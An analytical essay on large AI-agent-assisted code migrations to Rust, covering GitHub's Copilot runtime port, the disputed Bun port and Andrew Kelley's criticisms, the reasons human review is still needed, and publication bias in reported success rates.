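GitHub's port shows how much one engineer can direct while his team keeps releasing software. The Copilot runtime was a TypeScript program that needed Node.js, which includes the JavaScript engine V8. Programs in other languages had to start the runtime as a separate process and exchange messages with it. According to Engineer's Codex, GitHub wanted developers working in six languages to be able to load the runtime directly into their own programs.

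Toub ported one component per pull request and merged each into the main codebase, so the runtime was part TypeScript and part Rust for most of the project. According to InfoQ, the two parts communicated through N-API, an interface that lets Node.js programs call compiled code. The existing end-to-end tests ran against this mixed runtime throughout. The team published 135 releases during the port, more than one a day on average, so they could find a fault in a new component before building many others on top of it.

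Many agents could still work on one large component. Toub, quoted by Downie, describes parent sessions that start child sessions, each with its own branch and copy of the files. The part of the runtime that coordinates sessions took 15 child sessions. Separate copies avoid the problem Sumner had when Bun's agents shared folders and discarded each other's work, but somebody then has to combine the branches.

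In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate process and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program. Jovanović notes that running it inside another program is still optional, so users don't get the larger gain by default.

Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The average pull request was about 6,250 lines of Rust. If Toub had spent all three weeks reading, at 40 hours a week, he would have had to read about 6,700 lines an hour to finish. At a more careful 400 lines an hour, reading the whole port would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. GitHub therefore had to rely on tests and selective review, which accounts for much of the speed.

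Toub's colleagues contributed to interoperability, builds and review. The first two involve connecting translated components to everything else, which people also helped with in other ports where agents did the translation.

Neither Downie nor Engineer's Codex reports how many regressions the port caused. Their accounts are good evidence that one engineer can direct a migration of this size, but weaker evidence about how closely the new runtime's behavior matches the old one's. The team could keep releasing, which suggests that any faults were manageable.

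### The dispute over Bun

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published his objections to the Bun port a day after Sumner's account appeared. Neither man is neutral. Sumner's employer sells the model that did the work, while Bun had been one of the best-known programs written in Zig and had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind the language. Much of Kelley's post is about the breakdown of that relationship, but some of it is relevant to judging a migration.

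Kelley's most important objection is about the tests. Sumner argued that a million lines no person had reviewed could be merged because Bun's test suite would catch the mistakes. But the Zig version of Bun had passed the same suite and still had a long list of bugs. Kelley asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for the new code.

The test suite had missed memory bugs in Bun's Zig version, but it could still check the Rust port, partly because it only had to detect differences in behavior between the two versions. Finding all the bugs in the Zig version would have required tests for what Bun should do in every situation. An old bug that survives the port is not a regression, so the tests didn't need to catch it. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory bugs that the tests had missed, at least in safe code.

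This answer does not fully resolve the problem with Sumner's argument. The gaps in the test suite that hid old bugs could also hide new ones, and the suite missed all 19 known regressions. Bun's team evidently did not consider a passing suite enough for general release either, since it waited another three months.

The word "unreviewed" is also in dispute. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as disciplined engineering, citing the rulebook, the analysis of memory lifetimes, the trial run and the agents that reviewed every file. Those steps caught serious mistakes, but agents built on the same model may share blind spots, so two of them are probably a weaker check than two independent people. A good process makes a good result more likely, but it can't show how many errors remain.

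In a smaller dispute, Sumner says that Bun's team continuously fuzzes its runtime, while Kelley says the team told him in calls that it fuzzed nothing. A Hacker News commenter suggested that both could be true if the team had started only recently, which is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had the dates.

Kelley also questions how much of the improvement came from Rust. Sumner attributes the speed gain to link-time optimisation, which optimises the separately compiled parts of a program together. Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed, though it stopped being the default because of bugs in LLVM, the compiler software that Zig and Rust share. The smaller program file came from engineering work that Bun could have done in Zig. Kelley thinks that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, and that Bun had not spent enough.

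Like any before-and-after comparison, this one can't separate the effect of the new language from that of the months of concentrated attention that came with the rewrite. Rust still has a memory-safety advantage that effort alone does not provide, because its compiler also checks every later change.

Kelley's last technical point is about build times, because slow builds will delay every repair that people and agents make to Bun. The Zig compiler has about 600,000 lines, roughly the size of Bun before the port, and he measured 16 seconds to build it from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild it after an edit. He asks for the same figures for Bun in Rust. The question is reasonable, since compiling was slow enough that Sumner banned it during translation.

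Others criticise the code itself. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* quotes an expert who describes it as "unidiomatic, Zig-like code", although the resemblance to Zig was deliberate. The article also counts around 13,000 unsafe blocks that somebody will presumably have to check or clean up. It concludes that translation was never the hard part, so speeding it up doesn't help much. Checking every block once, at five minutes each, would take nearly 1,100 hours, or about 27 working weeks. That is a lot of work, but far less than the three engineer-years Sumner estimated for a port by hand, and the team can do it while users already have the new version.

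Production use is some evidence that the port works. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program for file names, found 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices by July. Many serious faults in common operations would have caused visible trouble on those devices. But Claude Code uses only part of Bun, and as a terminal program it would probably never trigger the regression in reloading web pages.

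The evidence doesn't fully support either side. The port works well enough for heavy use and cost far less than a manual one would have. But it also introduced errors that a very large test suite missed, and the cost of maintaining the code over several years is still unknown.

### Why people are still needed

People can agree about what happened in these migrations and still disagree about why agents needed so much help. The reason matters to a company deciding whether to invest in tests, invest in documentation or wait for a better model.

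One explanation is that agents can already write almost any migration but can finish only the parts whose results a machine can check. Anthropic calls the difference in effort between producing a solution and checking it a generator–verifier gap. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, considers the model behind Bun's port best at focused tasks with "clear reward functions".

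Anthropic's own two ports are good evidence that a language-independent test suite reduces the checking left to people. Claude wrote the first version of each port in about a week or less. Bun had such a suite, which Willison (2026) calls a crucial enabling factor, and the port then passed it within days. The Messages API had no such suite and needed months of checking. The contrast is somewhat less sharp when measured to general release, since Bun also needed months after its merge, but those months went largely into checks that the suite did not provide, which fits the same explanation.

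Others would say that agents lack knowledge that is not in the code. Even a perfect comparison shows only whether two outputs agree, not whether a customer depends on one of them or a regulator requires a particular form of rounding. A more intelligent model would not help if nothing it can read contains that fact. The clearest evidence is the rejected web-search fix, which was wrong but passed an excellent check. The Pragmatic Engineer's condition that a port needs an engineer who knows the code base very well also supports this view.

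It is less clear how much knowledge is permanently out of reach. Shadow traffic reveals many undocumented dependencies without anyone having to remember them, and engineers can write down their reasons for rejecting a fix. In principle, an agent could also have traced the web-search description to the service that supplied it. Old COBOL systems are harder because the people who knew the reasons have often retired.

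The remaining explanation is that current tools are immature but improving. Willison reports that Sumner did not expect the port to work when he began, and Kelley, who had good reason to play it down, admits that he had not thought the technology was ready. Newer models also do far better than their predecessors on Vals AI's migration benchmark. Some of the manual work in the table reflects the limits of older models. Google, for example, edited some files by hand because they were too long for Gemini at the time.

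Improvement has been slower on complete ports, where even the best model finished only six out of 120. Better models alone also can't fix a team's lack of time to review changes or a company's limit of one release a quarter.

The three explanations fit different parts of the work. Immature tools account for much of the editing that Google and Airbnb still did by hand, and the manual share should keep falling. Limited means of verification better explain the long testing periods at Anthropic, because the code had already been written. Missing knowledge explains why people had to choose what to preserve and had to reject some fixes that passed the tests. Even with better models and tests, someone will still have to take responsibility for the decision to release, although companies may choose to delegate more of it.

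To separate the effects of better models and better tests, a company could repeat one migration with a newer model and the same tests, then with the old model and better tests, and count the hours people spend each time. Vals AI's benchmark comes close to the first comparison, but its programs are small and nobody depends on them.

### The failures nobody publishes

Most published cases come from projects that finished. Engineer's Codex mentions that six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks and that X rewrote its web application in under six months. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved that product's runtime from Python to Rust while it was live. A company that spent $100,000 on a port and threw it away has little reason to write about it. Some failed attempts have been published, such as Mistral's first two and STAR's port of single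 files, but mostly because a later attempt succeeded.

Large ports can look much more successful than they are if companies publish their successes more often than their failures. Suppose 100 companies try a large port and 30 succeed. If half of the successful companies publish an account and only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see 15 successes and three or four failures, which suggests a success rate of about 80% instead of 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but published accounts almost certainly overstate the success rate.

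The cases also lack a comparison team that did the same job by hand. The savings are therefore mostly estimates, and no one knows how many regressions such a team would have introduced.

Ubuntu's Rust commands give a rough idea of how human rewrites go wrong. The uutils project began in 2013, long before coding agents, so people wrote much of the code themselves. The security firm Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds of review, Botmonster Tech reports, and Canonical disclosed 44 security vulnerabilities. The issues were logic mistakes in how the commands handled paths, permissions, raw bytes and errors, and none was a memory-safety bug. The new `rm` could bypass the guard against deleting the whole system, and `kill -1` could end every process the user was able to reach.

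Zellic found these 113 issues by searching for security problems, while Bun's 19 regressions are known changes in behaviour, and the two programs do very different things, so the counts don't show that agents are more careful than people. But the audit does show that a perfect port is the wrong standard for judging agents, because experienced programmers also lose behaviour when they rewrite old code.

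Google is unusually well placed to make a fair comparison because it repeats the same kind of migration many times. It could randomly assign similar IDs to developers with and without agents, hold both groups to the same tests and review, and record each group's hours. It would then have to count regressions for perhaps a year after release, since some would appear only when the IDs grew past the old limit.
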